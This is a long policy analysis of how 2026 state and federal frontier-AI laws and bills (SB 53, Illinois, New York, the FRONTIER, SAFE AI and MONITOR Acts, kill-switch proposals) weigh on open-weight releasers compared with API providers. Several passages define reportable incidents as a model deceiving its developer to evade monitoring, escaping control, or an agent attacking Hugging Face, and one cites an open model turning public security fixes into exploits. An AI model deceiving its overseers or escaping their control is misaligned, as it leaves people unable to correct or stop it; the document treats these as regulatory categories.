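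An audit would be a serious expense for a small lab, because few people have the expertise to do one and the largest developers will compete for them. California's abandoned plan would have delayed audits until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. Illinois requires them from 2028, but only for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If an audit cost $2 million, a company just above that threshold would pay 0.4% of its revenue. A small lab with $5 million in revenue would have to pay 40%, but Illinois exempts it.

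### Crossing the $500 million line

A hypothetical open-weight company has trained a model above 10^26 operations. It earns $480 million in 2026 and $520 million in 2027. Throughout 2027 it has only the lighter duties, because they are based on the previous year's revenue. On January 1, 2028, it becomes a large developer in all three states.

The company then needs a published framework in all three states and current registrations in New York and Illinois. California and Illinois also require a channel for employees to report dangers anonymously. The only grace period in these laws is for the audit. Illinois gives a newly large developer 90 days before the yearly audit duty begins, so this company must start engaging auditors from March 31, 2028.

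The sudden jump in duties is less harsh than it looks. A company can usually see by autumn that its revenue will pass $500 million, and it has until the new year to prepare. Even if all the extra duties cost $3 million a year, that is under 0.6% of its revenue, and hardly any growing company would turn away customers to avoid it.

A lab can also become large without increasing its own sales, because the laws count the combined revenue of all affiliates (companies under common control). If a company with $10 billion in sales buys a controlling stake in a lab that has trained a frontier model, the lab becomes large that day. Open-weight teams inside big groups such as Google therefore get no relief from the revenue threshold. This makes sense because their parent companies can pay for lawyers.

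### Incidents involving published weights

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, whatever their revenue. The laws define four kinds of incident in the same words, and these definitions fit a model that runs on its developer's own servers better than one that third parties run.

"Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" model weights is a reportable incident if it results in death or bodily injury. An API provider would have to report a theft that led to an injury. For published weights, what is unauthorised depends on the licence. Under Apache 2.0, neither copying nor modifying a model would be unauthorised. Under a stricter licence that forbids certain modifications, the same change could be a reportable incident. The definition thus gives a releaser a small reason to choose a looser licence.

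The July 2025 draft of SB 53 was worse in this respect because it didn't require an injury. A releaser with a restrictive licence might have had to report every forbidden fine-tune it found online. The September amendments limited the definition to cases that cause physical harm.

The laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The incident counts wherever the copy of the model runs. "Deploying" a model includes making it available for copying and modification, so a developer that publishes weights can't argue that it never deployed the model.

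But a developer only has to report incidents involving "its" frontier models, and none of the laws specifies whether a version modified by someone else still counts as the original developer's. SB 1047 did define derivatives. If a court decided that the modified version belonged to the person who modified it, perhaps nobody would have to report, because someone who has only lightly fine-tuned a model normally isn't a frontier developer. A court would probably avoid that result where the original model's abilities caused the harm, but a releaser has 72 hours to act and can't wait for a ruling.

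Losing control of a model is an incident if it causes death or injury. A developer that has published its weights could argue that it never controlled the downloaded copies and so couldn't lose control of them. The definition of this incident doesn't specify whose control matters, though the definition of catastrophic risk mentions the control of the "developer or user". A broad reading would include an agent that escapes its user's control on a hospital's computers and injures a patient. That reading serves the law's purpose better, since the patient's injury is the same whether the developer or the user lost control.

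Finally, developers must report when a model deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. This is the only kind of incident that needs no actual harm, so it gives a state its earliest warning. It can happen during training or on the developer's own API, but not in a copy someone else has downloaded and runs on their own machine, because the developer doesn't monitor or control that copy.

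Releasers can meet the deadlines for reporting incidents because the clock starts only when a developer knows enough. California counts from discovery. The New York State Senate (2026) version counts from when the developer decides that an incident has happened, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois uses the second of these tests. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that 72 hours is much shorter than California's 15 days. Under the 72-hour limit, a lab that gets convincing evidence at 6 p.m. on a Friday must report by 6 p.m. on Monday, and a small lab may need its only lawyer to work that weekend. The report is brief, however. It gives the date, why the event qualifies, and a plain description, and the developer can amend it later.

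The state laws require large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify and respond to incidents but, unlike the EU's code of practice, don't directly require them to search for incidents. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required monitoring procedures only "to the extent that the foundation model is controlled by the large developer", but the final law omits those words. An open-weight releaser can still satisfy the duty by describing what it does, such as reading reports from users and following the news.

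All three states also let members of the public report incidents. This is especially useful for open-weight models, because a hospital or a cloud company may know about an injury long before the developer does.

New York's law also helps releasers by letting a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm. This doesn't excuse the developer from reporting, but the developer can file a report about a modified model without necessarily accepting blame.

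### How well computing power tracks danger

Legislators chose 10^26 operations because more computing has generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate the number before training starts. In December 2026 Anthropic released figures that weaken the case for this threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train.

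In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points out that the figure also covers the later stages of training. A reply adds that "most" doesn't rule out the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. If they did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer. But the laws require transparency and incident reports only for frontier models, so a highly capable Claude model below the threshold would be exempt from both.

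Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He also said that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face outside the rules. A lower threshold might not have been enough to cover the attack. Unless it killed or injured somebody or did enormous damage, it would have counted only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in the way the definition describes.

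The compute threshold is therefore neutral in wording but uneven in a new way, because of two companies with equally capable models, the more efficient one can fall below it while the other has to comply. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, the same number as in the EU's AI Act. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. A company deserves some credit for supporting a rule that would cost it more, although Anthropic can also afford the paperwork better than a new rival could.

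Outsiders can also check an open developer's training compute more easily than a closed developer's. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Anyone can count the parameters in a published file. If the developer also discloses how much data it used, outsiders can tell roughly which side of the compute threshold it is on. Closed developers usually keep both numbers secret for competitive reasons. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to favour definitions that outsiders can verify, and by that standard a compute threshold works better for open models.

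No alternative measure is ready to replace compute. Kaplan's article mainly discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. Better algorithms reduce loss even when compute stays the same, so loss captures progress that a compute threshold misses. But it leaves out the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested loss as a basis for limits that labs adopt themselves, not as a legal definition that a prosecutor could use in court.

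### How well revenue tracks the ability to pay

Revenue is easy to check because companies keep accounts and pay taxes. A revenue threshold exempts labs whose fixed compliance costs are large relative to their revenue (a high *F*/*R*), but some of its effects have little to do with hardship.

A revenue threshold favours independent labs that give their weights away. An API provider earns more as more people use its model, but a releaser may have millions of users and almost no sales, so its revenue is a poor measure of how far its model has spread. The threshold is sensible if the concern is whether a company can pay an auditor. It is less suited to limiting the number of people who could misuse a model, because it is most lenient towards the developers who can do least about misuse after release.

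Revenue also excludes money from investors. A lab that has raised $2 billion and sells nothing counts as small, although it could easily pay for a yearly audit, while a company with $600 million in sales and even larger losses counts as large. Legislators could count capital as well, but a lab's valuation can change suddenly, and the laws are meant to let companies know early whether they are covered.

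The revenue threshold also has an odd effect on companies that use models published by others, because the laws count revenue of every kind, including grocery sales. A supermarket chain with $5 billion in sales might download a frontier model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tune it with 10^21. In California and New York, the chain would not count as a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself have used enough computing power to cross the computing threshold. Illinois's definition does not include the same wording. It covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications add the original training to the fine-tuning, so the chain could be covered there.

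A strict literal reading of this could make the supermarket a large frontier developer that needs an annual audit. The natural reading is that the chain must have used the computing power itself to qualify. A court would probably adopt that reading, because legislators who copied so much from California are unlikely to have meant the audit requirement to cover supermarkets. The agency in charge could clarify this in its guidance. Until it does, cautious lawyers may advise large companies to use the model through an API instead of fine-tuning downloaded weights, which would lose open-weight releasers some users.

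### Small developers with dangerous models

Critics of size exemptions argue that a biological weapon does the same damage whether the model that helped design it came from a company with $50 billion in sales or a lab with none. The falling cost of training makes this more pressing. If Anthropic can build some of the best models with under 10^26 operations, labs with less money should eventually be able to build equally capable ones, and some may publish the weights. The forum thread raises a similar worry about plans to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters, since dangerous training runs may soon fit on clusters too small to be monitored.

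California's legislature accepted part of this argument. SB 53's findings state that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that the state may then need more legislation. Under the July 2025 draft, the Attorney General would have had to send the legislature a plan promptly after finding that less wealthy developers could create substantial catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could also have updated the definition of a large developer by regulation, though not to include those less wealthy developers. The final law replaced these powers with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, which take effect only if the legislature acts. New York's office can consider further reporting requirements by regulation and can recommend changes to the act in its yearly report.

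Supporters of the exemptions reply that the companies with the most capable models are still mostly rich, so the laws cover most of the present danger while exempting nearly everyone who would struggle to comply. They can add that paperwork doesn't make a model safe. A lab that spent its last $2 million on an audit would have less money for testing, and none of the three laws would stop it from publishing a dangerous model as long as it had told the truth and followed its framework. Injured people can also still sue a lab below the size thresholds.

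The reply is convincing for audits but much less so for the cheaper duties. The case for an exemption rests on *F*/*R*, and *F* is tiny for a truthful statement or a one-page incident report. The laws already make this distinction for developers with less than $500 million in revenue, who must report incidents but don't need an auditor. They don't make it below the compute threshold. California and Illinois only encourage frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models. A lab that has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations has no duty under any of the three laws to report anything, even if it knows that its model helped to kill people.

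The right threshold depends on which duties it triggers. If the three states lowered it to 10^25 operations for large developers alone, as Anthropic recommends, the rules would cover more Claude models and a lab of Arcee's size would be unaffected. If they lowered it for everyone, Arcee's $20 million training run could cross it, and the lab would have to publish a short report with each model above the threshold and report any critical incident it learned of. Those duties are far less demanding than the ones in the EU's code for systemic-risk models above the same threshold.

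California has not settled these questions. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect the state's decisions about which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports by urgency to shape how it manages AI risks for years. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definitions are due by January 1, 2027.

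## Release approval and withdrawal orders: United States federal action and bills in 2026

None of the three state laws lets an official stop a model's release. The federal government started blocking releases in 2026 without a new statute, and members of Congress wrote bills that would explicitly authorize it to do so. An order to switch off a model can burden API providers more than open-weight releasers, because it only works if the company still controls the model.

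### The June withdrawal

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to provide its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, including Americans. It restored them on July 1, after 19 days.

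Anthropic had other models to sell during the 19 days. A small lab that earned all its income from one model on an API would have lost about 5% of a year's revenue, and perhaps some customers permanently.

Suppose Anthropic had instead published the weights of Mythos 5 on June 1. On June 12 it could have closed its download page and its API, but the copies people had already made would have kept running, in the United States and abroad. A business running its own copy would have had no interruption, which is why some customers choose open weights.

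A general rule that every developer must cut off foreign users on demand would be neutral on paper, but API providers would bear nearly all of the burden. The rule would be easy to justify if a model were dangerous in foreign hands, because providers can cut off access immediately. But a less disruptive option for American customers was to give providers a few weeks' notice, so they could check nationality when people open an account and keep serving those allowed to use the model.

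### How export law treats published weights

The Commerce Department enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which control the transfer of goods, software and technology. Sending an item abroad is an export, and so is releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States.

It is doubtful whether using a model through an API is an export, because the customer receives answers but not the weights. In a 2009 opinion on cloud computing, the Commerce Department advised that a company isn't exporting anything to customers by merely letting them use its computers over a network.

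The regulations are much clearer about published material. They don't apply to unclassified software and technology that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, such as material posted on an open website, and they don't normally require permission to publish. A company may therefore need a licence to sell foreigners a model's answers, even though it might not need one to give them the whole model. This is the reverse of what the rules should do if the aim is to keep a capability away from foreign users.

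The Commerce Department made the same distinction explicitly in a January 2025 rule that controlled the weights of the largest closed models and exempted published ones. Four months later, it announced that it would rescind the rule.

The Commerce Department could write an exception that keeps dangerous weights under export control even after they are published. Its regulations already do this for computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. The exception could stop a future release, but it couldn't undo an earlier one, because refusing an export licence doesn't retrieve copies that people abroad already have.

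### Foreign releasers and American hosts

American law has even less power over developers abroad, who now make up much of the open-weight field. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, Chinese labs have become the global default for open weights. Export controls cover some foreign products made with American technology, but publishing a model would normally take it outside those controls too, even if an official argued that training on American chips brought it within them. A lab with no staff, customers or assets in the United States can also ignore a fine.

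Hosts are easier to reach because Hugging Face and the largest cloud providers are American companies. A separate set of rules lets the Commerce Department ban dealings in technology from countries it classes as foreign adversaries, and in 2024 the department used them to stop sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A similar order could require American hosts to remove a Chinese model and cloud companies to stop selling access to it. That would end most commercial use in the United States, but people could still download the model from a site abroad.

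In July 2026 the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models, and most of the industry opposed the idea in an open letter (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). If a ban applied only to American labs, Chinese labs could still release their models, and Americans would have fewer models from developers that a court can hold to account.

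Khawam argues that export controls can still work on open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious one, since a lab needs them to produce weights and they can't be copied by download. Chips can still evade the controls, though. In early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through the company Megaspeed, which Huang denied knowing about.

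### From voluntary review to approval in practice

About ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing new models before release. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes these reviews as voluntary. According to a Lawfare analysis from October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, the government can see a model up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

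The arrangement was voluntary on paper, but OpenAI had good reason to agree when the government soon asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6, because it had seen Anthropic lose two models overnight. The Center for American Progress quotes OpenAI's announcement that, at the government's request, it was starting with a limited preview for a few trusted partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned to open access to everyone. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch.

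A limited preview suits an API provider such as OpenAI, which could admit a few customers, watch what they did, and add the rest later. An open-weight releaser could share its weights with a few partners under contract, but only before publication, and any partner could leak them.

The administration has since asked for more. In October it set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December 4 the force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Illinois gave large developers until 2028. As with the Illinois audit, the burden depends more on a developer's money and contacts than on how it releases its models. The biggest labs already work with outside testers, while a newcomer would have to find one by the end of December.

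### Why approval is final for published weights

If a regulator approves a model on an API and a danger appears in the third month, the regulator can still order the provider to add a filter, drop some customers or switch the model off. It can't reverse its approval of open weights once they are published. A refusal can be temporary in both cases, since the developer can apply again with better evidence.

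A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model will be useful for 24 months and brings benefits worth 1 unit a month. There is a probability *q* that it has a hidden danger, in which case it also does 100 units of harm a month. On an API, the provider notices the danger after one month and withdraws the model. The expected value of approval is then

24(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − 100) = 24 − 123*q*,

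which is positive as long as *q* is below about 19.5%. If the developer publishes the weights, the harm continues for all 24 months, and the expected value is 24 − 2,400*q*. That is positive only if *q* is below 1%.

The regulator applies one standard, that benefits must exceed harms, but the resulting limit is nearly 20 times as strict for open weights. Even if the open version were three times as useful, the limit would rise only to 3%.

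These numbers are invented, and real cases are less stark. A provider may take much longer than a month to notice a danger, or a thief may already have copied the model. Defenders may learn to cope with a published model in less than 24 months. If people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere, the release adds less than 100 units of harm a month. For a model with no serious capability for harm, *q* is close to zero and both releases pass.

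The difference also affects how officials behave. An official can correct a mistaken approval of an API model but will remain responsible indefinitely for approving dangerous weights. The official will receive little blame for useful research that a refusal prevented. An approval office with no deadline or duty to give reasons could therefore block deserving open releases by never deciding.

### The FRONTIER Act

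Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, developed the first detailed federal bill on these models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced on July 23 and referred to two House committees.

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws but sorts developers by size differently. A developer is "large" if, over the past 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The thresholds for "very large" are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

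The spending test fixes two problems with a threshold based only on revenue. A lab that has sold $60 million worth of access but spent $2 billion of its investors' money counts as large, though the states' $500 million revenue threshold would exempt it. A supermarket chain that fine-tunes a downloaded model doesn't count as large, because its billions in revenue come from groceries and it has spent very little on AI. But a developer must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to count as large, so a lab that spent $3 billion on training and gave its weights away could earn less than $50 million in three years and never qualify.

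The duties rise with size:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report before or at the moment of release, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer must also publish a risk framework, register with the Commerce Department, pay a fee, and hire an auditor every year.
- A very large developer must also hire a verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, that reports at least every six months on whether its precautions are adequate.

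The bill doesn't require approval before release. A developer can publish its report and its weights at the same time, which leaves outsiders no time to object before the first download.

The bill treats publishing weights as a change that can affect a model's risk. Its examples of a "substantial modification" include releasing a model weight, adding a feature and adding a new way to fine-tune. If the change calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk, the developer must publish a new report. A company that already sells a model through an API therefore can't rely on its old report when it publishes the weights. This is a small burden, and it applies while the company can still decide not to release them.

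Other clauses fit open weights less well. The July bill counts unauthorised modification of weights as an incident even if nobody is hurt, a flaw that California's legislators removed from SB 53. A LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace: the FRONTIER Act*, notes that three of the bill's four triggers for an incident report require no harm. Another of the three is "loss of control" of a model, and its meaning for published weights is as unclear as in the state laws.

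Small labs would be worse off on penalties under the July bill than under state law. The states fine only large developers, but the bill sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for any frontier developer and counts each day as a separate violation. A small lab above the compute line that filed an incident report five days late could face a penalty of up to $5 million.

The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. If labs keep learning to build equally capable models with less computing power, as Anthropic's figures suggest they will, more of those models will fall below the thresholds, and only Congress could extend the rules to cover them.

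After release, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a developer's training or deployment, according to another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so running a copy at home doesn't count. An order against deployment would shut down an API completely, but for published weights it would only close the developer's own download page.

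Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. The July version would have overridden the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place but still sets no binding federal safety standards.

### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Two stricter proposals appeared within weeks of each other. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. States could set stronger rules.

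As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before anyone, including the company's own staff, used it. The model would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

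In September, Senator Adam Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising suggestions. His MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, goes further. It would require approval before any release of an advanced model, with testing by independent organisations. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime, which would in effect write the administration's current practice into law.

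| Proposal | Who checks the model | Does release need approval? | How the government can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yearly auditors for large developers; licensed verifiers as well for very large ones | No | Emergency order by the Commerce Secretary |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The model must meet federal standards, and the Secretary can block it | Blocking a release, or an emergency order |
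| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes | Refusing approval |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators that certify themselves | No | Commerce must win a court order |

Open-weight release could continue under the SAFE AI Act. None of the terms that Hashim and colleagues report bans publishing weights, and a model that can't do much harm should pass a safety test however its developer releases it. For the most capable models, the outcome depends on the standards. If they measure what the model can do after someone else has removed its safeguards, an open-weight developer can pass by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. If they require the developer to be able to monitor users or halt the model after release, no open-weight model could pass.

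The draft's liability clause could matter as much as its tests. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. As with Trahan's CLAIM Act, a releaser would face far more liability if "their models" included versions that strangers had modified. A lab might then win approval to publish a model but decide not to because it couldn't insure the risk.

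The 18-month delay also favours developers that release weights before it ends. A developer that expects to fail the tests could release its weights in month 17, and later standards wouldn't remove them from circulation. An API provider would gain little by hurrying, since a regulator could still order it to switch the model off in month 19.

### Anthropic's draft and the shutdown bills

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

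The dispute was over how the government could block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order. The court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had worked on SB 1047, objected that the draft didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also override state frontier AI laws and stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

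Hashim thinks the draft reflects the interests of a company that the government has already targeted once. That seems right, though a company that lost two models because of a letter can reasonably want a judge involved. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state laws was not precise enough.

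A slow court case hurts the government much more when the model is open. If a judge takes six weeks to rule against a model offered through an API, the public bears six weeks of risk. But if the developer publishes the weights in the first week, the government can win and still have almost nothing left to stop. The procedure could work for open weights only if the government knew about the release beforehand and the court could pause the release during the case.

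Other proposals focus on shutting models down. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) announces the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026).

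Any such law has to settle the question that SB 1047's drafters faced, whether the duty covers copies outside the developer's control.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated over a bill that would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Under this bill the developer would have to sue, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government would. An open-weight releaser whose model was blocked would have to keep the weights private during the case. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by late September.

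### Whether publishing weights is speech

A law requiring a licence to publish weights would also raise a free speech question under the First Amendment. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. Vagle (2026) says in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections anyway.

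The nearest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s the government required an export licence to post encryption software online, and a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, challenged the rule. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint on source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) a third accepted that code can be speech but said that the government could still regulate what the code does, and it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

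Weights fit the third case better than the first two, because nobody reads billions of numbers to learn another person's ideas, as programmers do with source code. But researchers do study weights to find out how models work, and a developer may publish them for that purpose. A court could avoid the question by treating a licensing law as a rule about a dangerous tool, though the government would still have to show that the law didn't restrict much more speech than necessary.

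If weights count as speech, the approval procedure matters. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required that the censor decide within a short, fixed time, that a court rule promptly, and that the censor go to court and prove its case. Anthropic's draft comes close to meeting the third requirement. A licensing law like the MONITOR Act would need a firm deadline and quick access to a judge, which would also protect releasers from indefinite delay.

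This argument helps API providers much less, because they don't publish their weights. A provider could claim that its model's answers are speech, but in *Garcia v. Character.AI* the court wasn't prepared to accept that at an early stage of the case. Constitutional law might therefore protect an open release, which nobody can undo, more strongly than a hosted one, which the provider can end quickly. The government's best reply would be to point to that irreversibility. Even the justices who let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers in 1971 left room to stop a publication that would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Officials could never prove that for most models, but they might for one that would reliably help an amateur make a virus.

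## Whether open weights carry enough extra risk to justify a heavier burden

A government that restricts the publication of model weights needs evidence that publishing them is dangerous, whether or not courts treat weights as speech. The same evidence bears on whether a neutral rule is fair when it burdens open-weight releasers most. Both sides accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but they disagree about how much extra harm follows.

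### The case for a heavier burden

In *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (2023), David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee, makes an early and forceful case that open weights carry extra risk. He argues that a releaser can't recall or correct copies that people already have, see what people do with them, or stop people from removing the safeguards. The releaser also can't limit how much people use the model, so one scammer can write to any number of people.

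Harris worries most about organised groups such as crime syndicates, terrorists and hostile intelligence agencies. All of them can download an open-weight model, though few could train a comparable one, which can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Harris compares this to nuclear weapons, arguing that we shouldn't let more people get them just because some countries already have them.

Removing a dangerous model from a public site does little once it has spread. Harris's example is GPT-4Chan, which somebody built from published weights to imitate the hate speech on an internet forum. Hugging Face took it down, but only after more than 1,500 downloads, and it remained available elsewhere.

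The releaser also chose to give up control, while the people a misused model might harm had no say. This is a good answer to a developer who complains that a law demands the impossible, since the developer's own choice made it impossible. But it justifies holding the developer to account for the decision to publish, for example by requiring tests before release, rather than for failing to do things afterwards that nobody could do.

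Harris looked for special rules for open models and concluded that nearly all the sensible ones suited closed models too, though closed developers would find them much easier to obey. Harris therefore wanted no exemptions, and defended neutral rules knowing that their effects would be uneven.

Harris's proposals, however, would also cover many small labs whose models had shown no sign of danger. He suggested treating a model as high-risk if it met any one of several criteria, including a training cost above $100,000. Arcee's training run cost $20 million, 200 times that threshold. Harris does agree that some open models pose no threat.

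### What openness offers in return

Outside researchers who have the weights can examine a model in ways that an API doesn't allow. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses published weights for some of its safety research. Kapoor and colleagues say that providers regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment on them. But weights alone don't reveal the training data.

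Cheap open models put pressure on the prices of closed ones. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long test of hacking ability cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At advertised prices, the same amount of text would have cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. But low prices help attackers as well as customers. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that open models will do much to reduce concentration among chipmakers.

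Open weights can help protect privacy. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone else. For some countries, the alternative is to send data abroad. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI needs. Gomes also argues that restrictions would push people towards unsupervised tools. In one survey, 69% of organisations suspected or knew that their staff were using banned AI tools, but the survey was about public AI services, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of restricting open weights.

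Many harms also depend on something besides the model. A phishing email has to get past a spam filter, whether a person or a model wrote it. Someone who wants to make a virus may need synthetic DNA from a supplier, and Harris himself lists such suppliers among the places where governments should act. When these checkpoints work well, there is less need to burden the model's developer. They help much less when someone makes sexual images of a classmate at home and shares them in a private chat.

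### Measuring marginal risk

These arguments all depend on marginal risk, the extra risk that comes from the release itself. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing it. Most of these researchers were academics, but some worked at Meta, GitHub or Hugging Face, which publish or host open models.

*Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that in an October 2026 test, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were already public, but users hadn't yet received the updates that contained them. The attacks worked on six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each.

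1. **Identify the threat.** Here it is a criminal group that studies a public fix, works out which flaw it repairs, and attacks people who are still waiting for the update.
2. **Assess the existing risk without open models.** Skilled attackers could do this before, and they have long had automated tools for finding flaws. They need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. **Assess the existing defences.** Software companies pay outsiders to report flaws and add layers of protection, so that one flaw doesn't expose everything. Updates close the gap, but only once they arrive.
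4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to automate the search for flaws. Epoch AI has now shown that an open model can do closely related work, though its test wasn't a real attack. Closed models had reached GLM-5.3's general level of hacking skill months earlier. The open model mainly adds access that nobody can cut off. Even that advantage has limits, because security staff also look for flaws, and an API provider can't always distinguish them from criminals.
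5. **Consider how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Firefox's maker, Mozilla, could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. It could also use the same models to find flaws first.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** This analysis assumes that criminals could match Epoch AI's results and that users would install a faster update.

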